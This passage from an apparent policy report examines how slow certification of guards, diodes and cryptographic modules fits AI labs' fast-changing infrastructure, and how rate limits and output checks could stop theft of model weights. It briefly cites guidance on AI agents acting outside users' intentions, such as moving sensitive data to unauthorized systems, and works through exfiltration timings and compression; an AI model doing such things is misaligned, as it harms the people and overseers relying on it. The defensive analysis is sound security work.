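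Developers must install a supplier's patch if one exists. Otherwise they can remove or disable the affected function, or tell customers how to configure the product safely. NIAP also refuses products that contain unsupported components, and removes listed products when support for them ends. A certificate that once gave sites a reason to keep an old operating system would now lapse when support for that system ended.

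### The queue for cryptographic modules

The second scheme validates cryptographic modules against FIPS 140, a US standard. A module is the part of a product that does its encryption, and can be a chip, a circuit card or a software library. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect their data. Many guards depend on such modules, so fixing a flaw in an encryption library could mean waiting both for the library to be revalidated and for the guard to be recertified.

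An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends its results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which serves the US and Canadian governments. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, the module then waits for a reviewer, who sends comments back to the laboratory. The laboratory answers them, after more testing if necessary, and the CMVP makes a final check.

This queue has recently become much shorter. In a talk at an OpenSSL conference, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules on the programme's list in September 2025. The *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), kept by sec-certs, the project that studied Common Criteria certificates, shows 244 on 24 July 2026. By 30 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* was down to 181. Of the 172 modules it listed with details, only thirteen were waiting for a reviewer. Nine of those had started waiting on or after 28 October. The other four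 had been waiting since 2025, perhaps because nobody had paid the review fee.

NIST's list shows when each module entered its current stage, but not how long the whole process takes. Histories of individual modules give some indication of this. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Amazon module was on the list for at least 377 days before reaching the final stage in June 2026. It spent 329 of those days waiting for a reviewer and 48 in review and corrections. For an Intel module, sec-certs shows 250 days of waiting and 91 of review and corrections.

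Both modules joined the queue in 2025, and a new arrival would probably wait much less for a reviewer. But the whole process can still be slow. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still going through comments on 30 November, 195 days later. These figures exclude the laboratory testing that comes first.

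The programme has tried several ways to reduce the wait. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that it announced interim validation in February 2024. By then, only 19 modules had passed under the current edition of the standard, FIPS 140-3, for which the programme had been accepting submissions since 2022. Interim certificates involved a less rigorous review and lasted two years instead of the usual five. The programme stopped taking submissions for them on 1 December 2024, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. atsec thought the queue had improved a lot by then, but Lawlor said a year later that the 2024 measures hadn't shortened the process significantly.

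The programme next narrowed its reviews of some modules, such as simple software. Lawlor reported a target of no queue by mid-2026, which the programme seems to have nearly reached a few months late. Because some reviews were narrower, part of this speed may have come from checking less. NIST is also working on automation. NCCoE's *New Publication* describes a draft guide, open for comment until June 2026, on submitting test evidence in a standard form to streamline the review.

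Modules validated under FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the standard, were due to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, according to CMVP. Agencies may keep using them, but only in existing systems. Lawlor says that the programme no longer accepts revalidations under the old edition. A guard can therefore keep an old module, but a patched version of that module would have to meet the newer standard to be validated.

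### Choosing between the validated version and the repaired one

While a repaired module waits for validation, its users have to decide which version to run. FedRAMP's policy for the cloud services it certifies (FedRAMP, 2025) distinguishes a "validated module stream", which delivers only validated versions, from an "update stream", which delivers the latest patches, validated or not. FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream, because a known flaw can be a bigger risk than a missing validation.

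Suppose a cloud provider runs version 2.0 of an encryption library, which is validated. The developer then publishes version 2.1, which fixes a flaw but isn't validated yet. Under the policy, the provider could work through the decision like this:

1. It checks whether the flaw affects its service. If the service never uses the faulty code, there may be no reason to hurry.
2. It looks for a validated version that doesn't have the flaw. If there is one, it can install that and avoid the conflict.
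3. If there isn't, it finds out what version 2.1 changes. If the cryptographic functions are the same as before, the update will probably make the service safer overall. If they have changed, FedRAMP still generally prefers the update, especially if the algorithms have passed NIST's automated tests.
4. It considers whether staying on 2.0 could be safer. This might be true if other protections already block the attack, or if the developer has a poor record of getting modules validated.
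5. If version 2.1 removes the flaw and installing it is feasible, the provider updates promptly. Otherwise it gives agencies a plan for repairing the flaw or reducing the danger.
6. It tells FedRAMP and its customers which version it runs. It also keeps evidence that each major new version of the module goes to the CMVP within six months of release.

The provider must choose one stream as its default in advance, because switching between them is difficult and expensive. Staying with validated versions can also keep other software on the machine out of date. If the old library works only with an old operating system, the provider may have to keep running that system, with its flaws.

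The six-month rule covers only major versions, so a small patch might never go through validation on its own. The deadline is also for submission, not approval. If a module were submitted at the deadline and validation then took as long as it did for Amazon's module, customers would run an unvalidated version for about a year and a half.

FedRAMP kept this approach in its 2026 rules, which apply to existing certifications from January 2027. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), Class D services must use validated modules or their update streams, Class C services should, and Class A and B services may. In October 2026, FedRAMP clarified that a new algorithm doesn't count as part of an update stream. A provider can therefore rely on an old validation when installing a fix, but not when adopting a new algorithm.

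At least one developer, the encryption library maker Bouncy Castle, responded by offering an update stream from August 2025. It told customers they could install patches without breaking compliance as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same (Bouncy Castle, 2025). That is stricter than FedRAMP's policy, which generally favours the update even when those functions change. But FedRAMP's policy covers only cloud services in its programme, so the operator of a guard on a secret network can't use it to skip approval.

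### Three ways to approve a new version

| Method | Speed | What it can leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-evaluation | Often months to years; the Amazon and Intel modules took 377 and 341 days after laboratory testing | Functions outside the tests, and flaws published after the last search |
| Change review | 66 days for CertAgent/Dhuma | Anything that only the developer tested, and old flaws that the developer considers irrelevant |
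| Approval of the developer's update process | Potentially no wait for each patch | The contents of each patch, at least until a later review |

A full re-evaluation examines the most, but less than buyers might expect. Patel explains that in a NIAP-style evaluation, testers search public sources for known flaws, then try to break in as an attacker with limited time, skill and equipment might. They also test most requirements one at a time, so they can miss a fault that appears only when two functions interact.

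A change review is much faster, but it works well only if the developer describes the changes honestly and understands their side effects, and neither is certain. For example, the CertAgent/Dhuma date error came from parts of the program interfering with each other under heavy load, and such faults are easy to introduce by accident. European certifiers also seem to find it hard to separate small changes from large ones, since ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) gives practical examples of each.

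Under the third method, officials would approve the way a developer produces updates instead of each update. They could check who is allowed to change the code, which tests every version must pass and how the developer signs the result. Patel suggests that evaluators might certify this process and examine a sample of its output, but treats the details as an open problem. FedRAMP's update streams come fairly close because they let a provider install a patch before it is validated. However, FedRAMP relies mostly on documents about how the developer manages validation rather than on inspecting the developer's work.

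Of the three methods, only approving a process could keep up with daily releases, but it carries the same supply-chain risk as any fast route for patches. Sampling would catch a malicious update only if the evaluators picked that update and knew what to look for.

### Why a lighter process may not suit a guard

A light review is easiest to justify when a patch is far from the product's most important functions. For example, CertAgent/Dhuma's web pages could change without affecting how the product signed credentials. Much of a guard's code reads incoming files and decides what to release, so even a very small patch may need thorough testing.

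NIAP's definition of a crucial flaw also fits guards badly. If a filter misses hidden text in a document, the guard could send secrets to the low side, which would be among the worst flaws a guard could have. Under NIAP's rules this flaw wouldn't automatically block a listing, because it need not weaken the guard's encryption, reveal a password, give anyone extra privileges or run an attacker's code.

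Searching public vulnerability databases is less useful for guards than for widely used software. Thousands of people look for flaws in Apache Tomcat, and many publish what they find. Few outsiders can get hold of a guard, and those who find a flaw in one may keep it secret, so a clean search could mean only that nobody has published anything. Guards are also likely to face more capable attackers than NIAP's evaluations assume.

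Not every patch to a guard needs a full assessment. A patch to an encryption library that only protects an administrator's connection could probably go through a change review instead, particularly if separate hardware keeps that connection away from the filters. Patel advises developers to design products so that security patches touch the evaluated functions as little as possible. A guard's developer could do this by keeping the filters small and separate from everything else. The filters would still need thorough testing, but would presumably need patches less often than the operating system.

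Testers could also borrow from NIST's algorithm tests, which a developer can run automatically on every release. A laboratory could keep a large private collection of forbidden and permitted files, and run each patched guard against it within hours. This would catch a patch that made the guard stop removing location data from pictures, as long as the collection included pictures with location data. It wouldn't catch a kind of leak missing from the collection, so an independent reviewer would still have to read the changes to the filters.

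Frozen guards need attention even when there is no patch. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* describes re-assessment in Japan's Common Criteria scheme, in which testers look again at an unchanged product because methods of attack have changed. A guard that passed its tests five years ago may be much easier to break into today, even if its software is the same.

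## How fast AI labs' infrastructure changes, and what exits they plan for model weights

If an AI lab used a certified product to protect its model weights, the product would have to keep working while nearly everything behind it changed. The labs publish a lot about how much code they write but very little about how often they change the machines and connections the product would interact with.

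### Code, chips and model releases

The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company put into production, up from single digits in February 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). By September it was writing more than 90% of the company's code contributions. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) took that figure from the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October. In the three months to 30 September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

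AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, do much of this work. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development that month, under human supervision, up from none in February. Agents can work through the night, so changes no longer have to wait for office hours. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish how often new code goes live.

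Hardware changes more slowly. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, announced its Hopper generation in 2022 and its Blackwell generation in 2024, and its fastest network adapters went from 400 to 800 gigabits per second between the two. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI labs, that new security features in chips take years to develop and that labs have to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed.

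There is much less evidence about drivers, operating systems, storage and the file formats that hold weights, and no lab appears to publish how often it updates them. New chips usually need new drivers, so drivers probably change at least as often as chips do, with security patches in between. Anthropic is also taking over more of this maintenance. In October 2026 it added security goals to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety targets, because it was building its own data centres and running more "bare-metal" machines. On a bare-metal machine, the customer installs the operating system directly on the hardware and so has to update it.

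New models arrive every few months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to a closed group of partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. By mid-August it had two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk assessment, notes that the two have identical weights. A new product name therefore doesn't always mean a lab has new weights to move.

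### Why code volume is a poor guide

The 45-fold increase doesn't show how often a boundary product would need an update. Infobae points out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't explain how much of the code reaches production without human edits, or define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes.

Even an exact count of infrastructure changes wouldn't show how many of them affect a guard. A team could rewrite its entire training program without altering anything that leaves the cluster, while one new field in the format of a model's answers might make a guard reject every answer. Simulator updates on the Air Force's training network also varied in whether they affected the guard.

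It would be more useful to know how often a lab changes the type, direction or format of the data that crosses its boundary. No lab seems to publish that either. Such changes are probably far less frequent than code changes, because customers write software around a lab's message formats and complain when those formats change.

Fast change does create one good reason for independent testing. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked a gap for eleven months in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, in this case for help with chemical and biological weapons. The commentary doesn't give the cause, so the gap may have had nothing to do with speed. Still, a lab that can miss a gap in a filter for that long could presumably miss one in its network boundary.

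### Where the weights would sit

Most proposals for protecting weights build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research institute RAND in 2024. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 kinds of attack. They also defined five security levels, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and recommended a preliminary set of protections for each. A level describes a lab's whole defence, so it could not be assigned to a single product.

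Thiergart and colleagues set out what the highest level would require, assuming an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. Their design puts all the lab's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network contains smaller isolated networks, called "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the systems that must read them directly. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave. AI agents run their experiments outside the enclaves, on the rest of the isolated network.

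This arrangement keeps most of a lab's daily changes away from the inner boundary. Some still affect it, because training, fine-tuning and serving all need the weights and are what a lab most wants to improve.

The design borrows heavily from government practice, including the construction rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. But the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager acts as the accreditation authority, so the lab doesn't have to wait for an outside official. The person who accepts the risk therefore works for a company that may be in a hurry to release its next model.

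### What has to leave a cluster

A boundary product has to let legitimate traffic through, so its design depends on what that traffic is. There are four main kinds:

- **Model outputs.** These go to customers or to the lab's own agents. They are mostly text and fairly small, although images and video are much larger.
- **Finished weights.** After training, a copy of the whole model has to reach every data centre that will serve it. The largest legitimate transfer is therefore the very thing the boundary exists to stop.
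- **Training updates.** If one training run spans several sites, they have to exchange the adjustments that each has calculated. A full set can be about as large as the weights.
- **Results and logs.** Researchers need measurements from their experiments, and security staff need records of what happened. Anthropic aims to have centralized records of all its critical AI development by January 2027. A crash report could include some of the weights.

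No lab appears to have published how much data of each kind it sends. Thiergart and colleagues move the second and third kinds off the network. In their design, each enclave sits in one building, and anything too large for its outbound limit travels on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible and suggest, as a speculative example, carrying the updates between sites once a day.

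For model outputs, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends fixed formats and a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every message that leaves a serving machine must match a request that came in. An attacker inside the machine then can't start a transfer unless someone outside keeps sending requests. The rule would probably take some work to apply. For example, chatbots usually send an answer in many small pieces, and an agent may work for hours on one request.

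Labs also rent much of their computing, so some of these exits are on other companies' premises. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a lab's weights are no more secure than the providers that host them. A lab that wanted a guard or diode at such a site would need the provider to install it. Installing one should be easier at Anthropic's own data centres.

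### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are unusually large secrets, which makes a simple defence possible. If a device caps the rate at which data can leave, an attacker needs at least this long to copy a model over the network:

minimum copying time = size of the weights ÷ outbound rate limit

The cap works whatever method the attacker uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes, for example, that if a data centre has sent out only 10 gigabytes, nobody can have stolen more than that from it.

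Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 protections* calls them "preliminary" and describes them as one of more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Unusual bandwidth use can reveal an attempted theft, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected to eventually lower the limits so far that an attacker who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to copy the weights before being noticed. It hasn't published the limits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic's controls as a strong guarantee against theft, which is more than Anthropic claimed in 2025.

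The strength of the guarantee depends on how much data must leave the enclave. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), each stored in one byte, so the weights take up one terabyte. Suppose also that 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic reported, work outside the enclave, and that the model writes 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for each of them. At four bytes per token, the agents would receive a total of 6 megabytes a second. An attacker who could use all of that capacity could extract the whole model in about 46 hours.

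That is far too fast to be reassuring, but the lab can reduce the outflow:

| What leaves the enclave | Outbound rate | Minimum time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| All the text the model writes | 6 megabytes per second | 46 hours |
| Only the final answers, if nine tenths of the text is the model's intermediate reasoning | 0.6 megabytes per second | 19 days |
| The same answers, compressed to a tenth of their size | 0.06 megabytes per second | 193 days |

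Thiergart and colleagues recommend removing the intermediate reasoning, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues for compression, since text compresses much better than weights do. That paper also proposes a more extreme arrangement, in which the strongest model sends out no text and only answers questions from a weaker model outside, which writes the reply. The answers to ten yes-or-no questions would take up ten bits.

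A real thief would need longer than these minimum times, because using the whole allowance would cut off 30,000 agents and somebody would notice. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need a hundred times as long, but one who accepted a slightly worse model could round the weights and copy less data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on the weights being much larger than the necessary outputs. This looks achievable for a lab's own research, but it would be much harder for a public service with hundreds of millions of users, which would have to rely more on checking what it sends.

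By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype running on its live service that tests whether outputs come from a given set of weights. The check might catch an attacker who replaced a model's words with pieces of its weights, because the model wouldn't have written the resulting text.

A rate limiter has a great advantage for certification because it counts bytes without interpreting them. A new model doesn't affect it, nor does a new message format that would force an update to a guard. Even very fast networks inside the cluster needn't affect it, because 6 megabytes a second is a tiny fraction of what one modern adapter can carry. The limiter may still need a new setting if the lab starts protecting a smaller model, which an attacker could copy sooner. Testers could allow for this by approving a range of limits in advance.

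But a limiter is useless for protecting small secrets. A typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long, and a thief who had stolen an encrypted disc of weights from a courier would need only the key to read it. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the keys in protected hardware for this sort of reason. Research ideas are small too. RAND researchers warn that they can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen, and a few pages describing a better training method would pass through any practical limit in a moment. They would also be hard to stop with a guard, which would have to recognize a valuable idea among thousands of ordinary messages.

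### Data centres built around fixed software

Some designers would rather keep the software fixed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes purpose-built sites that only run already trained models. Data diodes would separate the parts of each site, and designers would use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, for the protocols connecting those parts. RAND believes proven technology is enough to build such a site today.

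The design requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that this rules out many uses, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March 2026, proposes a similar design with custom equipment, no networking, few people on site, and work that can tolerate delays and interruptions. Of all these proposals, a site like this would be the best fit for a slow approval process and the worst fit for an AI lab's research, since researchers couldn't change the software.

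On 5 May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, looked into which systems would take longest to change, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The change is encouraging, but the prototypes mostly tested how much productivity staff would lose. Anthropic hasn't published the results, and it didn't try to give the prototypes equivalent physical security.

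Competition makes lost productivity matter more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends RAND's fourth security level for the whole industry, because Anthropic might fall behind if it adopted such measures alone. The same reasoning would apply to a lab that volunteered to wait for government approval while its competitors didn't.

Few of these plans mention approved products at all:

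| Proposal or control | What limits the exit | Does it ask for approved cross-domain products? | Approval time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues, 2024 | Outbound limits, among many other protections | Irregular's summary mentions none | None in the summary |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Rate limits and blocking of suspicious traffic | No | Not discussed |
| *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025 | Rate limits, fixed formats, matched requests | Neither approved products nor named devices | Not discussed |
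| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | A hardware rate limiter, with encrypted media for larger transfers | No, but it requires validated encryptors between sites | Not discussed |
| RAND, August 2026 | Data diodes and formally verified protocols | Similar devices; RAND's summary doesn't mention approval | None in the summary |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Isolated environments, at the prototype stage | No | Not discussed |

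Thiergart and colleagues come closest to asking for approved products. They quote a federal catalogue of security controls that links preventing data theft to cross-domain solutions and guards, but they ask for a rate limiter in their own guidance. They require the encryptors between a lab's buildings to contain modules validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the standard behind the validation queue described earlier, and suggest NSA-certified encryptors if the government will cooperate. A lab that followed the draft would therefore still depend on one government approval process for encryption, but not for the device that guards the weights.

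The draft's lack of attention to approval times is a weakness because its plan has a deadline. The draft aims for labs to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. If a lab chose an approved guard or diode, the approval could be one of those things too.

### Whether a government would test a lab's boundary

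No government body appears to offer evaluations of cross-domain products to private AI labs. The US laboratory assessment requires a government sponsor, which an AI lab protecting only its own weights wouldn't have. A lab that ran models for the military might find a sponsor, but the approval would cover the military's connection, not the rest of the lab's network.

Government agencies take an interest in the labs' security. On 20 October 2026, NSA (2026) announced guidance from its Super Intelligence Security Center, several other agencies, and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance contains ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intentions, for instance by moving sensitive data to an unauthorized system. The announcement includes no offer to test equipment. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security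 Analysis* (2026), compares AI data centres with older supercomputers to find gaps in their security, and gives basic recommendations.

Outside experts have mostly asked the government for other kinds of help. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends incident reporting, shared intelligence and a map of the supply chain. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues expect that some security measures against the most capable states might need government support and years of preparation.

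A lab could buy a diode or guard that had already passed testing for government use, if the vendor was willing to sell it. The design would be well tested, but for the government's kinds of data and settings. Vendors can also submit commercial products for Common Criteria evaluation or FIPS validation without a military sponsor, although neither scheme seems to test whether a device stops a model's weights from getting out.

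Private testing may be the most realistic choice for now. An AI lab could presumably hire one of NIAP's commercial laboratories to attack its rate limiter and review each new version. The AI lab would receive no certificate, but it could set its own timetable.

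## Approval cycles set against an AI lab's rate of change

The argument against using approved cross-domain products in an AI lab is short, and has three premises:

1. An approval covers one frozen version of a product.
2. A lab changes its systems faster than approvals arrive.
3. The lab's changes reach the approved product, so they need approval too.

If all three are true, the lab must either stop changing its systems or let the approval go out of date. The same worry arises outside AI. *Security Certification in the Age of Connected Cows*, a post from the software industry group SAFECode, asks how any certification scheme can keep pace with modern software development.

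Versions are frozen for government users, and the Department of Defense may disconnect a guard that departs from its approved configuration. But some parts of a guard are meant to vary. Loughry explains that when sites can write their own rules, certifiers test the product with a representative set of rules, and the accreditor later tests the site's actual rules. A site can therefore change a rule without sending the whole product back to the laboratory, although the accreditor may want to review the guard again.

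A private lab can patch a device that protects only its own weights without anyone's permission, unless a contract requires it. It could buy an approved guard and install an unapproved patch the same day. It would lose the assurance of independent testing for that version, but nobody would disconnect it. For such a lab, approval is only evidence, and the lab can decide for each patch whether that evidence is worth the wait.

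AI labs change their software daily, but their hardware changes more slowly. Nvidia's last two chip generations came about two years apart, so an approval that took nine months could still remain useful for more than a year.

The remaining premise is that changes affect the approved product. The Air Force's training network is good evidence for this, because Danner and colleagues had to assess every hardware and software change on the high side for its effect on the guard. But that guard depended on the detailed meaning of the simulators' messages, and other devices depend on much less.

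### How long a fix waits

Suppose a developer submits fixes in a bundle every C months. Approval takes T months and installation takes D months. A fix that is ready at a random moment waits half a cycle, on average, for the next bundle to leave, and then goes through approval and installation:

average wait = C/2 + T + D

The average number of fixes waiting is the number that arrive each month times the average wait in months. If testers review one bundle at a time, the time between bundles (C) can't be shorter than the time it takes to test one (T), because a new bundle would arrive before they finished the previous one.

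If bundles of fixes go out for review every ten months (C), review takes ten months (T) and installation takes one (D), the average fix waits 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 months. If two fixes arrive each month, an average of 32 are waiting, with ten held for the next bundle, 20 in review and two awaiting installation. A fix that just misses a bundle waits 21 months.

Suppose the developer submits a bundle every month, a change review takes one month, and installation takes a week. The average wait falls to 0.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.75 months, and only 3.5 fixes are waiting.

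All these inputs are illustrative. The ten-month figure is how long one guard's certification took in 2009 and 2010, according to Loughry, but one month for a change review may be optimistic. If bundles and reviews each took 66 days, as the CertAgent/Dhuma change did, the average wait would be about three and a half months.

| Illustrative case | C (months) | T (months) | D (months) | Average wait (months) | Fixes waiting, at two a month |
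|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, one bundle at a time | 10 | 10 | 1 | 16 | 32 |
| Full review, two bundles at a time | 5 | 10 | 1 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Review in half the time, one bundle at a time | 5 | 5 | 1 | 8.5 | 17 |
| Monthly change review | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

Shortening reviews helps much more than hiring a second team of testers. When reviews run back to back, C equals T and the average wait is 1.5T + D, so each month cut from the review shortens the average wait by a month and a half. A second team only lets bundles leave more often. It would also be testing a version built on one that the first team hadn't yet approved, and might have to start again if the first team rejected that earlier version.

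An urgent fix can skip the wait for a bundle but still needs review, so it would take 11 months in the slow case and five or six weeks in the fast one. Both are far longer than the three days that CISA allows civilian agencies for the most dangerous flaws.

The formula also treats T as fixed, but a large bundle probably takes longer to review than a small one. Suppose a review takes one month plus 0.4 months for each fix in the bundle. If one fix arrives each month, back-to-back reviews settle at about 1.7 months each. With two fixes a month, they settle at five months. With 2.5, they never settle, and each review takes a month longer than the one before. A modest rise in the rate at which people find flaws could therefore turn a tolerable delay into one that keeps growing, which is a good reason to choose a device with little software.

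### Four changes, followed through three designs

A lab could put an approved rate limiter or data diode at the edge of its cluster, use a guard that inspects everything leaving, or have the whole cluster accredited, including every machine and program.

Suppose the lab then updates its AI chip drivers, adopts a new file format for its weights and installs faster network links. Later, somebody finds a flaw in the approved system's own software.

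| Change | Rate limiter or diode | Content-inspecting guard | Fully accredited cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip driver update | No effect | Usually no effect | Needs review |
| New weight-file format | No effect on the device, but the limit may be too high | Depends on whether the guard blocks known formats or permits them | Needs review, because the programs that read the weights change |
| Faster network link | Usually no effect | No effect unless the guard needs new network hardware | Needs review of new adapters, switches and drivers |
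| Flaw in the approved system's own software | Needs review; probably rare | Needs review, often of the code that decides what may leave | Needs review, and the flaw could be anywhere in the cluster |

#### A rate limiter or diode

The premise that changes reach the product mostly fails here, because a rate limiter only counts bytes.

The weight format raises a problem because the limit depends on how small a useful copy of the model can be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, which found that a thief could probably compress a model to about one bit per parameter if they could retrain it afterwards. The one-terabyte model in the earlier example would shrink to an eighth of its size, 125 gigabytes. At 0.06 megabytes a second, the minimum time to copy it would fall from 193 days to 24.

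A thief can compress a model before sending it out, whatever format the lab uses. Thiergart and colleagues calibrate the limit on outbound data to the size of the model, but the lab should calibrate it to the smallest copy worth stealing. It would then have to lower the limit when someone invented better compression, even if nothing inside the lab had changed. If testers have already approved a range of limits, the lab can change the setting within that range without a new approval.

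If the cluster gets faster links, the lab can leave a slow port at the boundary and put an ordinary switch in front of it.

A slow port also helps when the limiter has a flaw. If an attacker switched off the limit on a 400-gigabit link, one terabyte could leave in 20 seconds, and a one-week wait for a patch would be far too long. On an old 100-megabit port, the same theft would take at least 22 hours. That is still too little time to wait for the patch, but it gives security staff a chance to notice and pull the cable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a related choice for links between groups of chips, where adjustable limits are more flexible than limits built in at the factory. For weights, the safest arrangement is probably an adjustable limit set below a fixed physical one.

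A diode is equally unaffected by changes in drivers and formats, but it controls only the direction of data flow. It blocks both the model's answers and its weights if it points into the cluster, and neither if it points outward, so a lab that wants to use its model still needs something to limit or inspect the output. An inward diode may also become a bottleneck as training data grows, and the lab would then have to add another approved unit.

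#### A guard that inspects content

A guard filters data by its format, so the effect of a format change depends on how the lab writes the guard's rules. If the guard blocks files that look like model weights, files in a new weight format could pass through until the developer added a filter for them and got it approved. A guard that permits only text in a fixed format would reject those files without an update, so the stricter rule is safer and needs fewer approvals.

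Driver updates usually leave messages unchanged, but they could cause problems if the guard checks answers by running the model again, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes. A new driver can slightly change how chips round numbers, which occasionally changes a word in the answer. The guard might then flag legitimate answers until someone loosened its tolerance. That would give a thief more room to hide data, so testers should review the change.

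A faster link matters only if the guard must connect to it directly. The lab could handle more messages by adding approved guards in parallel, which is simpler than replacing the network hardware in each guard.

An AI lab probably couldn't put guards deeper inside the cluster. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the fast networks that join AI chips, known as accelerator fabrics, have no points at which to inspect traffic or enforce rules. The guard therefore has to sit at the edge, where all outgoing traffic comes together.

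The guard's own flaws are the serious problem, because each message it reads may contain an attack. The delay calculation applies in full to these flaws, and a lab that followed government practice could wait 16 months for a repair in the slow case. The lab could reduce the harm by recording what passed under each version of the guard. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this for data coming into a lab, so that staff can scan it again when detection improves. For data going out, a second scan would reveal a leak but couldn't undo it.

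#### A fully accredited cluster

In this design the approved item is the whole cluster, so nearly every change affects it. The number of fixes also grows. If the cluster's software needed 20 fixes a month instead of two, the slow cycle would leave 320 waiting. Reviewers would also struggle to examine bundles of 200 fixes properly.

Large clusters add another difficulty because a lab can't update every machine at once. Danner and colleagues had this problem with only eight sites. They sometimes had to keep one site accredited on the old software while they tested the new software at another. Accurately tracking which versions the board had approved was one of the hardest steps. A lab that updates thousands of machines in stages would also have to get approval for running the old and new versions together.

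RAND's design, with its fixed software and formal methods, would avoid most of this, but its proofs would still need maintenance. Danner and colleagues recall that maintainers of high-assurance guards in the 1980s often had to redo proofs, repeat certification tests and rewrite accreditation documents after a change. Modern tools can check a finished proof automatically, but someone still has to repair it when the design changes.

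There is a case for accepting these drawbacks. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". The slides give no figures for this, but a rate limiter does leave gaps. For example, it won't stop an attacker who wants to sabotage a model or steal a small secret. A fully accredited cluster could protect against both, if the lab is willing to leave a finished model unchanged.

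### Remedies, and the assurance they give up

#### Certifying a smaller part

A device with less software is likely to have fewer flaws that need fixing. Everfox's *What the XZ Backdoor Tells Us* makes this case for filters built on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a developer can configure after manufacture. These filters have no operating system, so an attack like the XZ backdoor, malicious code planted in a common Linux compression tool, has nothing to infect. Everfox sells these filters, but it reports that the US Raise the Bar rules require hardware filters of this kind, which suggests that the NSA agrees at least in part. Adam, who has no commercial interest in the filters, also expects savings from hardware versions.

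Developers can also certify one component and build on it. Green Hills Software put its INTEGRITY-178 operating system through a demanding evaluation of the kernel's ability to keep programs apart. The operating system now appears in the baseline list's entry for a larger product called TCTS II. This is evidence that a certified component can go into an approved product, but not that approval is faster, because the company doesn't publish how much time the earlier certificate saved.

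The lab gives up assurance about everything outside the certified part. A kernel that keeps two programs apart can't detect whether one of them is releasing the wrong file. A developer may also leave too much outside the certified part, as Ivanti did when it had its remote-access product certified without any test of remote access. The part to certify is small and easy to identify in a rate limiter, but a guard's filters are both its most complicated part and the part that most needs testing.

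#### Keeping the interface fixed

The lab can change whatever produces the messages as long as their form stays the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that applications reach a model only through a narrow, hardened interface. This is sensible, and it would leave a guard with far fewer kinds of message to parse.

A rate limiter doesn't need a stable format, but a guard does, and it also needs the meaning of each field to stay the same, as the Air Force found with its training network. Testers have a much harder time checking meaning than format.

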